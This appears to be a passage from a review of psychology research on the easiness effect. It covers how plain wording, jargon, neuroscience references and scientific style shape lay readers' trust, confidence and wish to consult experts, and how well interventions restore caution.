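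The reverse test is to keep the text the same and change what readers believe about the subject. In *You'd Better Ask an Expert*, Scharrer, Stadtler and Bromme (2014) warned readers that the topic was very complex. The warning reduced the easiness effect but did not eliminate it. If misjudged complexity were the whole explanation, a warning that readers fully believed should have eliminated the effect. But some readers may not have believed the warning, or may have forgotten it once the text turned out to be easy. The result therefore fits either a mixture of both mechanisms or misjudged complexity alone, with a warning that only partly worked.

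The climate study is evidence for misjudged complexity on some measures but not on others. Pilot readers found the easy texts equally easy on both sides of the issue, so if fluency explained the effect, the easy texts should have raised credibility and trust on both sides. Credibility and trust clearly rose only where the claim fitted the students' beliefs. Misjudged complexity could explain this, because a text that contradicts readers' beliefs might well alert them that the subject is complicated and so stop them from misjudging it. But agreement changed in favour of the easy text by about the same amount on both sides, as fluency would predict.

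Research on jargon mostly supports the fluency explanation. *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon made information about new technologies harder to process, and this difficulty made readers more resistant to persuasion. Explaining the terms may not help much. Hillary Shulman, one of these researchers, says of a later study, "You can tell them what the terms mean, but it doesn't matter" (Ohio State University, *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics*). She thinks readers have already decided that the message isn't for them. If that is right, the feeling of difficulty matters even when readers have what they need to understand the text.

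Fick and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation in one experiment. Readers' sense of fluency statistically accounted for part of the link between jargon and the author's credibility, but their judgments about their own understanding did not. This analysis has the same weakness as adjusting for rated ease. Fick and colleagues controlled the jargon but not how fluent the text felt, and readers who liked the author for some other reason may have described the text as easier. The experiment also found no overconfidence, so it could not show what causes it. Fluency is therefore the better-supported explanation for why easy texts seem credible, but it is still unclear why they sometimes make readers surer of their own judgment.

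### Whether easier texts deserve more confidence

Readers may be justified in giving the easy version of an argument more weight than the difficult one, because they understand it better and so have more information with which to judge it. The easiness effect is therefore not necessarily a bias. Kerwer's participants understood the plain-language summaries more accurately, so some of their extra confidence may have been justified.

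Bayes' rule supports this reply. In the earlier invented example, smoking would fall after an advertising ban in 80% of cases if the claim were true and in 20% if it were false. Suppose that readers of a difficult report mistake a rise for a fall, or a fall for a rise, 30% of the time. The probability that a reader *thinks* the report shows a fall is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the claim is true, and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 if it is false. A reader who thinks the report shows a fall, and who knows about this risk, should raise their confidence in the claim from 50% to 62%, instead of to the 80% that would be right if readers made no such mistakes.

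| The report (invented numbers) | Chance of misreading it | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly understood | 0% | 4 | 80% |
| Easy | 5% | 3.3 | 77% |
| Difficult | 30% | 1.6 | 62% |

The 15-point difference between the easy and the difficult report is not a bias, although an experimenter would record it as an easiness effect. The experimenter would also find that readers of the easy report were justifiably more confident.

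Clear writing may also be a sign of honesty. Plain explanations make an author's mistakes easier to catch, and an author with a weak case has a reason to be obscure. Fick's participants therefore had some reason to see more integrity in an author who used less jargon. The sign is weak, however, because people who want to mislead the public can write clearly too.

The reply does not explain all the experimental results. A difficult argument should be less informative, so readers should stay closer to what they believed before. In the climate study, students' agreement with claims that fitted their beliefs fell from 5.30 to 4.79 after they read a difficult text *in favour* of those claims. Someone who understood nothing should have stayed at about 5.30. Perhaps students took the obscure writing as a bad sign, or had expected a better argument, but poor understanding alone doesn't explain why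 they became more doubtful. However, the fall is only half a point in a small sample.

Understanding a summary is also different from being able to judge the research behind it. A reader may understand that a survey found a link between two attitudes without knowing whether the sample was suitable or the statistics were sound. Salzmann and colleagues, using a question adapted from Kerwer's study, asked participants whether they could evaluate "the veracity of the corresponding study". A plain-language summary gives non-experts little help with that, so understanding it better justifies more confidence about what the researchers found, but not much more about whether they were right.

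Salzmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which easy texts also made plausible scientific misinformation more persuasive than difficult texts did, even under a label warning that fact-checkers disputed it. The readers may have been reasonable, since someone who properly understands a plausible argument may be right to move toward its conclusion even if that conclusion is false. But clearer writing made their beliefs less accurate, so the benefit of better understanding depends on what people are reading. Plain language should help on average in a field where most published claims are sound, but much less on a website that mostly publishes quackery.

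*How to Communicate Science* (Sauerland, 2024) reviews 171 publications and recommends plain language. Researchers who want the public to understand science have good reason to do the same. To test whether plain language also improves non-experts' judgments, they would need to give readers easy and difficult texts for both true and false claims, then ask which claims are true and how sure the readers are. If ease only improves understanding, readers should get better at telling true claims from false ones, at least where the arguments differ in quality. If ease makes claims feel true, readers should accept more of both kinds.

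## Experiments on jargon and the outward marks of science

Several groups of psychologists have found that adding technical terms to an explanation sometimes makes it more appealing. Others have found that readers trust a text more when it follows the conventions of scientific writing or mentions scientists' studies. These results seem to contradict the easiness effect, in which difficult wording puts readers off, but the researchers often asked readers different questions about very different texts.

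### When jargon makes an explanation more satisfying

In 2025, Cruz and Lombrozo published nine experiments with 6,698 participants on when jargon helps an explanation and when it hurts. In the first three, people read explanations of little-known phenomena, such as why scented candles cause bladder cancer. They rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each explanation was, from 1 to 7. The three experiments differed in the quality of the explanations:

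- **Circular**: burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to bladder cancer. This does little more than restate the claim.
- **Minimal**: the candles cause physical, chemical and biological changes that make bladder cells replicate uncontrollably. This hints at a mechanism without saying what it is.
- **Complete**: the candles release dangerous chemicals, which attach to people's genetic material and damage it, so that bladder cells replicate uncontrollably.

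Each explanation had a plain version, a version with jargon added, and a version in which jargon replaced some of the ordinary words so that the length matched the plain one. The jargon for the circular explanation was "base excision repair", one of the ways cells mend their DNA.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing words | Comprehensibility, plain | Jargon added | Jargon replacing words |
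|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 (n.s.) | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

(The jargon columns give the change from the plain version, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.)

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. When it replaced plain words in a better explanation, readers found the text less comprehensible and less satisfying, much as the easiness effect would suggest. Circular explanations with added jargon still scored only about 3.5, lower than minimal explanations in plain words. Jargon apparently made the circular explanations seem less bad without making them seem good, though this comparison is rough because different people rated the two kinds.

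Cruz and Lombrozo think readers notice when a circular explanation leaves something out, and then assume that the technical term supplies it. A complete explanation has no obvious gap, so the term only makes it harder to read. To test this, they asked 1,014 people how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon made circular explanations seem more complete and raised satisfaction with them by 0.80, but made no difference to satisfaction with complete ones. Perceived gaps statistically accounted for a little over half of the gain.

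Jargon might also make explanations more satisfying by making the author look like an expert. It raised the author's apparent expertise for both complete and circular explanations, but made only the circular ones more satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that apparent expertise can't be the whole reason. They are probably right, but their argument isn't conclusive, because jargon raised apparent expertise more for circular explanations, and readers given a complete explanation have less need to care who wrote it.

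Readers could also have learned something from the terms, so in the next experiment, with 509 people, the researchers scrambled the letters, turning "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" into "dryholysis and egenacidosis". The nonsense words still made circular explanations more satisfying, both in this experiment and in another where 1,012 people read the explanations as social media posts.

### Making readers notice the gap

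Researchers tried to undo the effect in two further experiments. In one, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate, and then rated it again. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. Among people who read circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to about 0.55.

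In the other experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations before and after having to write their own. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Satisfaction with the plain explanations rose slightly, so people weren't just lowering all their ratings because being asked again after a hard task suggested they had been too generous. The writing task seems to have shown people that the jargon had taught them nothing, although it didn't remove the effect completely.

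The same people predicted how good someone else would think their explanation was, both before and after they wrote it. In the last experiment, 421 new participants rated these explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo excluded writers who had copied an answer, refused to give one or said they didn't know. Of the remaining explanations by people who had read jargon, only 22% contained any jargon.

| What the writer had read and written | Predicted rating before writing | Predicted rating after writing | Rating by others | Correlation with others' ratings, before | Correlation, after |
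|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a plain explanation | 2.81 | 2.97 | 3.31 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read jargon but left it out | 3.60 | 3.13 | 3.45 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Read jargon and kept it | 3.91 | 3.59 | 4.23 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that people who read jargon would overestimate their own explanations, but on the whole people underestimated them. The middle row comes closest to the predicted result, since people there expected 3.60 before writing and received 3.45.

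In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers found that people who went on to leave out the jargon were the only group whose predictions before writing did not correlate significantly with the ratings they received. Cruz and Lombrozo call this group "uniquely uncalibrated", which is too strong. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a difference as large as that between correlations of 0.06 and 0.15 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. All the groups predicted their ratings poorly. Even at the highest correlation, 0.30, predictions accounted for only 9% of the variation in the ratings.

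The raters were laypeople too, and they gave the best ratings to explanations that kept the jargon, so this measure also differs from calibration in the usual sense. A writer who repeated "base excision repair" and expected a high rating would have counted as well calibrated without understanding the term.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known experiments of this kind are about the brain. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) tested whether irrelevant neuroscience stops people from noticing that an explanation is poor. One topic was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was only that people make more mistakes when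 they judge what others know. Some readers were also told that, according to brain scans, the curse happens because of frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes research on 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, who thought it made good explanations worse.

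According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it restated what the reader already knew in terms of the brain. But a reader who sees that "brain scans indicate" a cause may reasonably take this as empirical evidence and suppose that researchers have tested the explanation. A non-expert would need to know something about brain imaging to see that a scan showing activity in the frontal lobe would fit the good explanation and the bad one equally well.

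Later researchers investigated what makes such sentences attractive. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that people also prefer longer explanations, though Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length did not fully explain the effect. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes related experiments in which people who compared a good explanation directly with a bad one usually picked the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain made an explanation more attractive, with or without jargon.

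Brain images make arguments much less persuasive than people once thought. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated a well-known experiment on these images ten times with nearly 2,000 people and found little or no effect. In *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, Farah and Hook found little evidence that brain images unduly influence people, and pointed out that Weisberg's 2008 experiments had not used such images.

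The effect of written neuroscience has held up better. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 participants, that found a mild effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or rated how convincing something was. So mentioning the brain may make people like an explanation more without making them much more inclined to act on it.

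Väth and colleagues also ran two studies. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, either good or bad and with or without neuroscience, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it). The students' ratings were more like those of Weisberg's experts than those of her novices. However, the students saw only one topic, and the results varied a lot from year to year.

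The second study covered 18 topics and had 430 participants, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised its ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in the 2008 study. Good explanations scored higher than bad ones at every level of expertise, but the difference was surprisingly small.

Prior beliefs can also affect how people judge a study. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, gave people a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. Readers thought the study was sound when its result fitted their beliefs and criticised the same study when it did not.

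### Scientific style

Besides using jargon, a text can look scientific by citing sources, describing methods or using cautious language. The finding that readers believe texts with such marks more is called the scientificness effect. In *It should at least seem scientific!*, Thomm and Bromme (2012) examined in two studies whether laypeople know what makes a text scientific and whether this affects how credible they find it, since a reader could think a text looks like official science and still not believe it. They also asked whether laypeople distinguish their own verdict on a text from the one they would expect an expert to give.

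Relying on style is a partly justified form of indirect evaluation. Bromme, Scharrer and Stadtler (2015), in *Is It Believable When It's Scientific?*, note that whether a text follows scientific conventions is a clue to its integrity and so to its validity. An author who describes the method lets others look for faults in it. The clue is weaker for non-experts, who can see that a text describes a method but often can't tell whether the method was good.

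Scientific texts are usually harder to read than popular ones, so the scientificness effect and the easiness effect could work against each other. Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries*, separated the two effects by varying ease and scientific style independently. Each of their 1,467 lay readers read four short research summaries. A more scientific style made both the text and its author seem more trustworthy. Ease affected neither judgment, and the effect of style did not depend on how easy the text was to read.

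Style mattered less to readers who rely on their own opinion to decide what is true, and more to readers who believe in checking several sources. This is a little worrying, since teachers usually recommend checking sources. But readers who trust only themselves have no reason to consider signs of good science, whether those signs are misleading or not. Style also mattered more to people with a strong need for cognitive closure, who dislike being left without a definite answer.

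An author who has done no research can still copy the style of scientific writing. In *The illusion of credibility*, Hämmerli, Beisbart and colleagues identified features that make a social media post look scientific, then varied them. Their results support the idea that pseudoscientific posts benefit from these features.

### False claims that cite scientists

*Misplaced trust* (O’Brien, Palmer and Albarracin, 2021) tested in four experiments how citing scientists affects belief in an article. In the first two, Americans read that a government laboratory had created the fictional "Valza Virus" and covered it up. In the later experiments, participants read that genetically modified food causes tumours. One version of each article cited scientists and their studies, and the other made similar claims but cited activists. Participants rated their belief in the article from 1 to 5.

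The first three experiments also measured trust in science. The table gives the estimated belief of people one standard deviation above and below the average trust.

| Topic and sample | High trust, cites scientists | High trust, cites activists | Low trust, cites scientists | Low trust, cites activists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, 532 online workers | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| Virus, 472 people from a national panel | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
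| Modified food, 605 online workers | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

People with high trust in science believed the false claims more when an article cited scientists instead of activists, while the change had little or no effect on people with low trust. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that trust in science makes people vulnerable to pseudoscience. But people with high trust never believed an article more than people with low trust did. They were more sceptical than people with low trust when the article cited activists, and most or all of that difference disappeared when it cited scientists.

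The figures for low trust may also be misleading. Five of the eight questions about trust were worded so that agreement counted as distrust. Someone who strongly agreed with everything would score 2.5 for trust, almost exactly one standard deviation below the average in the first experiment. They would also give the article the highest belief rating, whichever version they read. A few careless participants of this kind would make people with low trust look credulous and indifferent to references. The researchers used an attention check to exclude careless participants from the first two experiments, but a survey error made the check unusable in the third.

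In all three experiments, people who knew more about scientific methods tended to believe the claims less. One test question was about the best evidence that an exercise gadget builds strength, and the right answer was a trial in which its users could lift heavier weights than people who had used ordinary dumbbells. But in the third experiment, references to scientists had more effect on people who knew more about methods, though only when the article described a real peer-reviewed experiment on animals that the journal had later retracted. The article didn't mention the retraction, so knowing about methods could not help readers detect it.

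In the fourth experiment, participants listed three things before they read the article on modified food. Some listed times when people needed to think for themselves and not blindly trust what they were told. Others listed ways science had saved lives or helped humanity, and a control group listed interesting landscapes. Many participants failed the attention check, so the researchers ran the analysis with and without them.

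| Reminder | Average belief, 382 who passed the check | Average belief, full sample |
|---|---|---|
| Think critically | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Science helps people | 3.40 | 3.44 |
| Landscapes (control) | 3.54 | 3.43 |

The reminder to think critically reduced belief compared with the control group in both analyses, whether the article cited scientists or activists. The reminder about the benefits of science had no significant effect in either analysis. The difference between the two reminders was significant only in the full sample, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that one works better than the other.

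Because all the articles were false, any increase in doubt looks like an improvement. A reminder not to trust "media or other sources" could make people doubt a sound article on vaccines just as much. Using only false articles also makes trust in references to scientists look like a mistake. Outside the laboratory, a claim that cites a study may be true more often than one that cites an activist, and if so, readers are right to believe it somewhat more.

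### How far the results fit together

The experiments conflict most clearly on whether jargon puts readers off or pleases them, largely because the texts differed in quality. Scharrer's arguments had some content, and readers preferred them in plain wording. Cruz and Lombrozo found the same preference when jargon replaced words in a complete explanation. Jargon pleased readers only when the plain text had almost no content.

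The difference in measures explains more of the discrepancy. Readers rating satisfaction were told, for example, that scented candles cause cancer and rated an explanation of why, whereas readers in the easiness experiments had to decide whether the claim was true. Readers can find an explanation satisfying and still want an expert to confirm it. In Cruz and Lombrozo's first three experiments, jargon made readers more inclined to seek an expert's advice, as difficult texts did for Scharrer's readers. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that readers may treat jargon as a placeholder for something other people understand, in which case their satisfaction is not necessarily irrational.

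| What the researchers varied | Quality of the text | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon added (Cruz and Lombrozo) | Circular | Satisfaction | Higher |
| Jargon replacing plain words (Cruz and Lombrozo) | Complete | Satisfaction | Lower |
| Plain words replacing jargon (Scharrer and colleagues) | Argument with a mechanism | Agreement, confidence, desire for an expert | More agreement and confidence, less desire for an expert |
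| Scientific style and ease (Jonas and colleagues) | Summaries of research | Trustworthiness | Higher with scientific style, no effect of ease |
| References to scientists (O'Brien and colleagues) | False claims | Belief | Higher |

Some results still conflict. Kerwer's 166 readers found plain-language summaries more credible than abstracts, while Jonas and colleagues, with nearly nine times as many readers, found that ease had no effect on trustworthiness. Kerwer's summaries also differed from the abstracts in length and content, but Fick and colleagues changed only the amount of jargon, in a sample almost as large as Jonas's, and readers still thought the author more honest when there was less of it. The result from Jonas and colleagues concerns trustworthiness, so it isn't evidence against the easiness effect on readers' confidence or their desire to consult an expert.

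The neuroscience experiments don't fit well with the idea that jargon works by filling gaps. If that were the only reason it worked, irrelevant neuroscience should improve bad explanations more than good ones. In Väth's online study, its effect did not depend significantly on the quality of the explanation, though the study fell well short of its planned 1,000 participants and could have missed a modest difference. Plain references to the brain also worked as well as jargon, which is puzzling. People may be responding to the suggestion of a deeper cause rather than to unfamiliar words. That would fit a follow-up study that Väth and colleagues mention, in which people preferred explanations in several sciences when they referred to a more basic level, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. It would not easily explain why "dryholysis" works, unless a word that sounds like chemistry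 is enough to suggest that somebody has found a deeper cause.

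## Studies of confidence and of willingness to ask an expert

Readers who find a text persuasive may still want someone better qualified to check it. In Cruz and Lombrozo's first experiments, jargon made circular explanations more satisfying but also made readers more inclined to seek an expert's advice. Overconfident readers, however, may not ask for help when they need it.

### Articles for the public and articles for experts

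In most experiments on the easiness effect, psychologists wrote the texts themselves. *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) used published articles instead. Fradera describes the experiment in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (British Psychological Society, 2017). The participants were 73 Germans with an average age of 34 and a range of educational backgrounds. Each read four scenarios in which an imaginary friend with a health problem wanted to know, for example, whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure.

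An article about relevant medical research followed each scenario. Two of the four articles came from publications for experts, such as the medical site Springer Medizin, and two came from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. The researchers reproduced them word for word but hid where they had appeared.

Both kinds of article made participants believe the claims more. But after a popular article they agreed more, were more confident in their own judgment and were less likely to say they needed an expert. Fradera points out that they still weren't completely confident. They found both kinds of article credible, and Salzmann and colleagues don't list the 2017 experiment among those in which readers found easier texts more credible. Readers may therefore become surer of their own judgment without trusting the author more.

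Using real articles makes the result more relevant to everyday reading but its cause harder to identify, because a tabloid story and a digest for doctors differ in more than vocabulary. The digests kept more technical detail, and if that included the limits of the research, their readers had good reason to be less sure.

### How much readers still want an expert

The desire to consult an expert can weaken and still be strong, so the ratings themselves matter as well as the difference between them. In the climate study, when the claim fitted the students' beliefs, their average desire to consult an expert was 4.86 out of 7 after a difficult text and 3.88 after an easy one. Since the middle of the scale is 4, easy wording moved the average from mildly wanting an expert to roughly neutral. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 58% of students would have chosen 5 or higher after a difficult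 text and about 37% after an easy one. (One passage of *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* reverses this effect, but the paper's table and discussion both support the direction given here.) Students' average trust in their own judgment after an easy text was only a little above the middle, at 4.56.

The students most wanted to gather more information and then decide for themselves. This option averaged between 5.02 and 5.63 in the four conditions, and in each it scored higher than deciding on present knowledge or relying on an expert. The wording of the statement about experts may partly explain this. To agree with it, students had to be willing to identify a particularly competent and credible expert, consult that person and "rely on their judgment". Someone who would ask a climate scientist but still make up their own mind might reject this statement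 and choose the one about gathering information. The ratings may therefore understate how many students would talk to an expert.

Students also trusted their own judgment more after the second and fourth texts than after the first, although nobody had told them whether their verdicts were right. This increase doesn't explain the effect of easy wording, because the researchers varied the order of the texts. But it suggests that people can gain confidence simply by giving several verdicts in a row.

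The ratings were even lower in the 2025 experiment with animated videos. Salzmann and colleagues had predicted that the plain-language versions would raise three ratings, but the difference was significant for only two.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Plain-language videos | Videos of scientific abstracts | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the study | 5.16 | 4.56 | 0.60 | < .001 |
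| Confidence in evaluating whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | 0.41 | .027 |
| Ability to decide without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 0.22 | .19 |

Easier material can raise people's confidence, but even after the easier videos, the average student leaned towards saying that they could not evaluate the study and could not decide without more information.

Salzmann and colleagues suggest two reasons why the third effect did not appear. Making a decision involves more commitment than forming an opinion, and the question mentioned talking to an expert, which may have reminded students that they ought to. However, Kerwer's readers had answered much the same question and did show the effect. The two sets of videos also differed less in ease than the climate texts did. Students rated the videos 5.68 and 5.13 for comprehensibility, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, compared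 with at least 1.6 in the climate study. A difference of 0.22 points could be a real effect too small for the study to detect.

The evidence that easy texts weaken the desire for an expert is less consistent than the evidence that they raise confidence. Salzmann and colleagues list five experiments by Scharrer's group in which easier texts reduced this desire, but they omit the group's 2019 and 2022 experiments. Their review also cites an experiment by Mohajerzad and colleagues that found the effect in practitioners who read about educational research. But the much larger experiment by Fick and colleagues found no such effect, so an ordinary effort to avoid jargon probably does little to reduce people's desire for expert help.

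### Rating, explaining and rating again

People can overestimate their understanding without reading anything first. Someone might think they know how a zip works, for example, until they have to explain what the slider does to the teeth. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Gaining insight through explaining?* (2021), an article in the *International Journal of Science Education, Part B*, describes how researchers demonstrate it. People rate how well they understand a natural phenomenon or a mechanical object, try to explain it in detail and then rate their understanding again, and the second rating is significantly lower.

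The experimenter does not have to tell people that they are wrong, because they find out when they try to explain and fail. But discovering their own ignorance may not account for the whole drop. People also learn from the attempt how much detail the experimenter has in mind, so they may apply a stricter standard the second time.

One proposed cause is that people mistake what experts know for what they know themselves. They may feel they understand something better if they hear that experts understand it, or if they can easily look it up online. Another proposed cause is that people know what an object is for, or what it does in general terms, and mistake this for knowing how its parts work. If the first account is right, one drawback of the division of cognitive labour is that experts' knowledge makes other people feel less need to consult them.

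The 2021 study tested whether writing an explanation would also make people more modest about their knowledge of something they had just read about. Its 155 participants, all native German speakers, read a news article about using artificial intelligence to predict severe weather by detecting comma-shaped clouds in satellite images. Then 79 of them explained the topic in writing to an imaginary acquaintance, and the other 76 did not. Everyone rated their own knowledge and experts' knowledge from 1 to 7, before and after these tasks.

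Writing an explanation did not significantly change how participants rated their own knowledge or experts' knowledge. It also didn't make them more inclined to defer to experts or more willing to admit that their views on the topic might be wrong. Reading the article had a clearer effect. Participants rated experts' knowledge of the topic about 2.5 points above their own, but after reading, their ratings of their own knowledge rose about half a point more than their ratings of experts' knowledge, which still left a large gap.

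The researchers also report that, contrary to their expectation, people who wrote an explanation relied slightly more on their own judgment. I wouldn't put much weight on this. The researchers say they corrected the result for testing several measures, but p = .03 is the uncorrected value. Correcting for all six measures would raise it to about .20.

Writing an explanation may not have humbled these participants because the article had given them something to repeat. Their explanations averaged 57 words and were mostly summaries. Of the 79, 62 gave a simple causal account, and only eight mentioned scientific uncertainty or said that they came from a single article, even though the article had reported that the algorithms detected the clouds with 99% accuracy but predicted severe weather with only 64%. By contrast, Cruz and Lombrozo's participants had read circular explanations, which gave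 them little to repeat, and writing their own explanations reduced the appeal of jargon.

The study also excluded anyone who initially rated their knowledge at 5 or more. This makes sense for a study of non-experts, but participants rated themselves, so some of those excluded may have known very little and only thought they knew a lot. Those people were the most likely to show the illusion.

Another result suggests that confidence doesn't necessarily make people less willing to consult experts. Participants who rated their own knowledge higher were slightly more inclined to defer to further experts, with correlations of 0.17 for knowledge of the topic and 0.19 for knowledge of the scientific methods. These correlations are weak, and people interested in a subject may both feel informed about it and want to hear from specialists. But if feeling informed strongly discouraged people from asking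 experts, the correlations should have been negative.

### Attempts to restore caution

Psychologists have tried several ways of making readers of easy texts more careful, some of which involved changing what readers believed about the subject. In *Easy to Understand but Difficult to Decide*, Bromme, Britt and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of learning that a claim is controversial. In 2014, Scharrer and colleagues told some undergraduates that knowledge about a health topic was complex, told others that it was not, and gave a third group no description. By complexity they meant how much is known about the topic, how complicated the relationships between its concepts are, and whether experts have several views of it.

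Other experiments gave readers a reason to doubt the text itself. In *Judging scientific information*, Scharrer, Stadtler and Bromme (2019) ran experiments with 48 and 53 students, attributing health texts to more or less credible sources. In *Watch Out*, Scharrer, Pape and Stadtler (2022) gave 41 people texts that made fictitious health claims, some with a warning that independent fact-checkers disputed the claims.

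In the 2025 study, 77 of the 179 students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute animation about the easiness effect. It described the effect, its causes and the harm it can do, and suggested ways to resist it.

An intervention could make readers more cautious about every text, or it could reduce the advantage of easy texts over difficult ones. The table lists these two results separately.

| What the researchers did | Which measures moved | What happened to the advantage of easy texts |
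|---|---|---|
| Presented the topic as controversial, 2013 | Agreement and trust in one's own decision | Shrank on these measures, but not for credibility or the desire for an expert |
| Described the topic as complex, 2014 | Reliance on one's own decision | Shrank but did not disappear |
| Named a less credible source, 2019 | Agreement and confidence, both lower | Remained |
| Added a warning label, 2022 | Agreement and credibility, both lower, and a stronger desire for an expert | Remained |
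| Showed a video about the easiness effect, 2025 | None | No detectable change |

(The entries for 2013, and the separate measures for 2022, follow the summary by Salzmann and colleagues.)

Of these measures, only warning labels clearly made readers want an expert more. The labels also made readers more sceptical, but didn't change how much easy wording helped a text. How useful labels are depends on how well fact-checkers choose which claims to label. The experiment doesn't show how readers would react to a label on a true claim, because all its claims were fictitious.

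The 2019 result is partly encouraging, because students agreed more strongly and confidently with the more credible source, and this effect was larger when the sources differed more in credibility. Because the ease of a text also affected students' judgments, Scharrer and colleagues conclude that non-experts do not sufficiently appreciate how important sources are. I think that goes a little too far, since it can be reasonable to consider both the source and an argument that one understands. It would be worrying if a reader believed an easy text by a quack over a difficult one by a specialist.

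Telling readers that a topic was controversial or complex addressed the easiness effect more directly. Telling them about controversy reduced the effect of easy wording on trust in their own decisions, but did not change the effect of easy wording on their desire for an expert. Readers may see little point in consulting one expert when they have just learned that the matter is in dispute, in which case making them less sure of themselves would not necessarily lead them to consult one.

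Reading texts that contradicted their beliefs also made students in the climate study less sure of their own judgment. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* suggests that teachers could use this effect by showing students information that contradicts their misconceptions and then discussing how much background knowledge a sound judgment requires. That study did not test such a lesson, and doubt about one misconception may not spread to other subjects.

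The 2025 study was too small to test well whether the video reduced the easiness effect, so the video's apparent failure is not conclusive. Average confidence was 3.26 among students who saw the video and 3.33 among those who did not, so it clearly didn't make students much more cautious overall. But to reduce the easiness effect, it had to narrow the gap in confidence between students who watched the easier summaries and those who watched the harder ones. A rough calculation from the published ratings suggests that even if the video had completely removed a gap of 0.41 points, the researchers would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the change.

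The video was also short. Salzmann and colleagues modelled it on training videos that had reduced other biases, but several of those lasted half an hour or more and included everyday examples. Students watched this one at home, where they may not have paid much attention. They also had to remember a general lesson and apply it to four later videos, whereas a warning label appears on the text the reader is judging.

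### Whether less confidence is better

Lower confidence counts as an improvement in these experiments, but whether it is one depends on how often readers are right. The following example uses invented numbers for two readers who respond to a warning in the same way.

| Invented reader | Verdicts that are right | Confidence before the warning | Confidence after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 55% | 75% | 60% |
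| Ben | 80% | 75% | 60% |

The warning reduces Anna's overconfidence from 20 points to 5, but it increases Ben's underconfidence from 5 points to 20. An experimenter who records only confidence would see the same drop in both people and count both as successes.

Researchers have seldom checked whether the verdicts in these studies were correct, so they can't tell how many readers resemble Anna and how many resemble Ben. A trust rating of 4.56 out of 7 also can't be compared directly with the share of right answers, because it isn't a probability. To make that comparison, researchers would need to ask readers how likely they think their verdict is to be correct.

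The climate study allows a rough check of whether lower confidence made the students better calibrated, because its claims were real. On average, the students leaned towards the scientific consensus on all four claims. They were less confident in their judgements of the two claims that contradicted their beliefs, even though they were right to doubt them, so their lower confidence didn't obviously improve their calibration. However, average agreement is a poor guide to how many students were right.

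Overconfidence about learning is better supported. *Gaining insight through explaining?* describes an experiment in which students watched the same lecture delivered fluently or haltingly. Both groups learned the same amount, but those who watched the fluent version were more confident that they had learned a lot. The article also cites a study about genetically modified food in which the people who thought they knew the most knew the least. Both studies compared confidence with performance, which the easiness experiments mostly don't do. But the lecture experiment tested what students remembered, not how well they could judge whether the lecturer was right.

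Confidence can also help people decide which of their verdicts to check, and average confidence doesn't show how well it does this. Suppose someone judges 100 claims, gets 70 right and has time to ask a reliable expert about 30. If their confidence is unrelated to whether they are right, about nine of those 30 verdicts will be wrong, and the expert will raise their score to about 79. If they are least sure about the 30 they got wrong, the expert will raise it to 100. A warning that makes them equally less sure of everything changes neither figure, because they will still ask about the same 30 claims.

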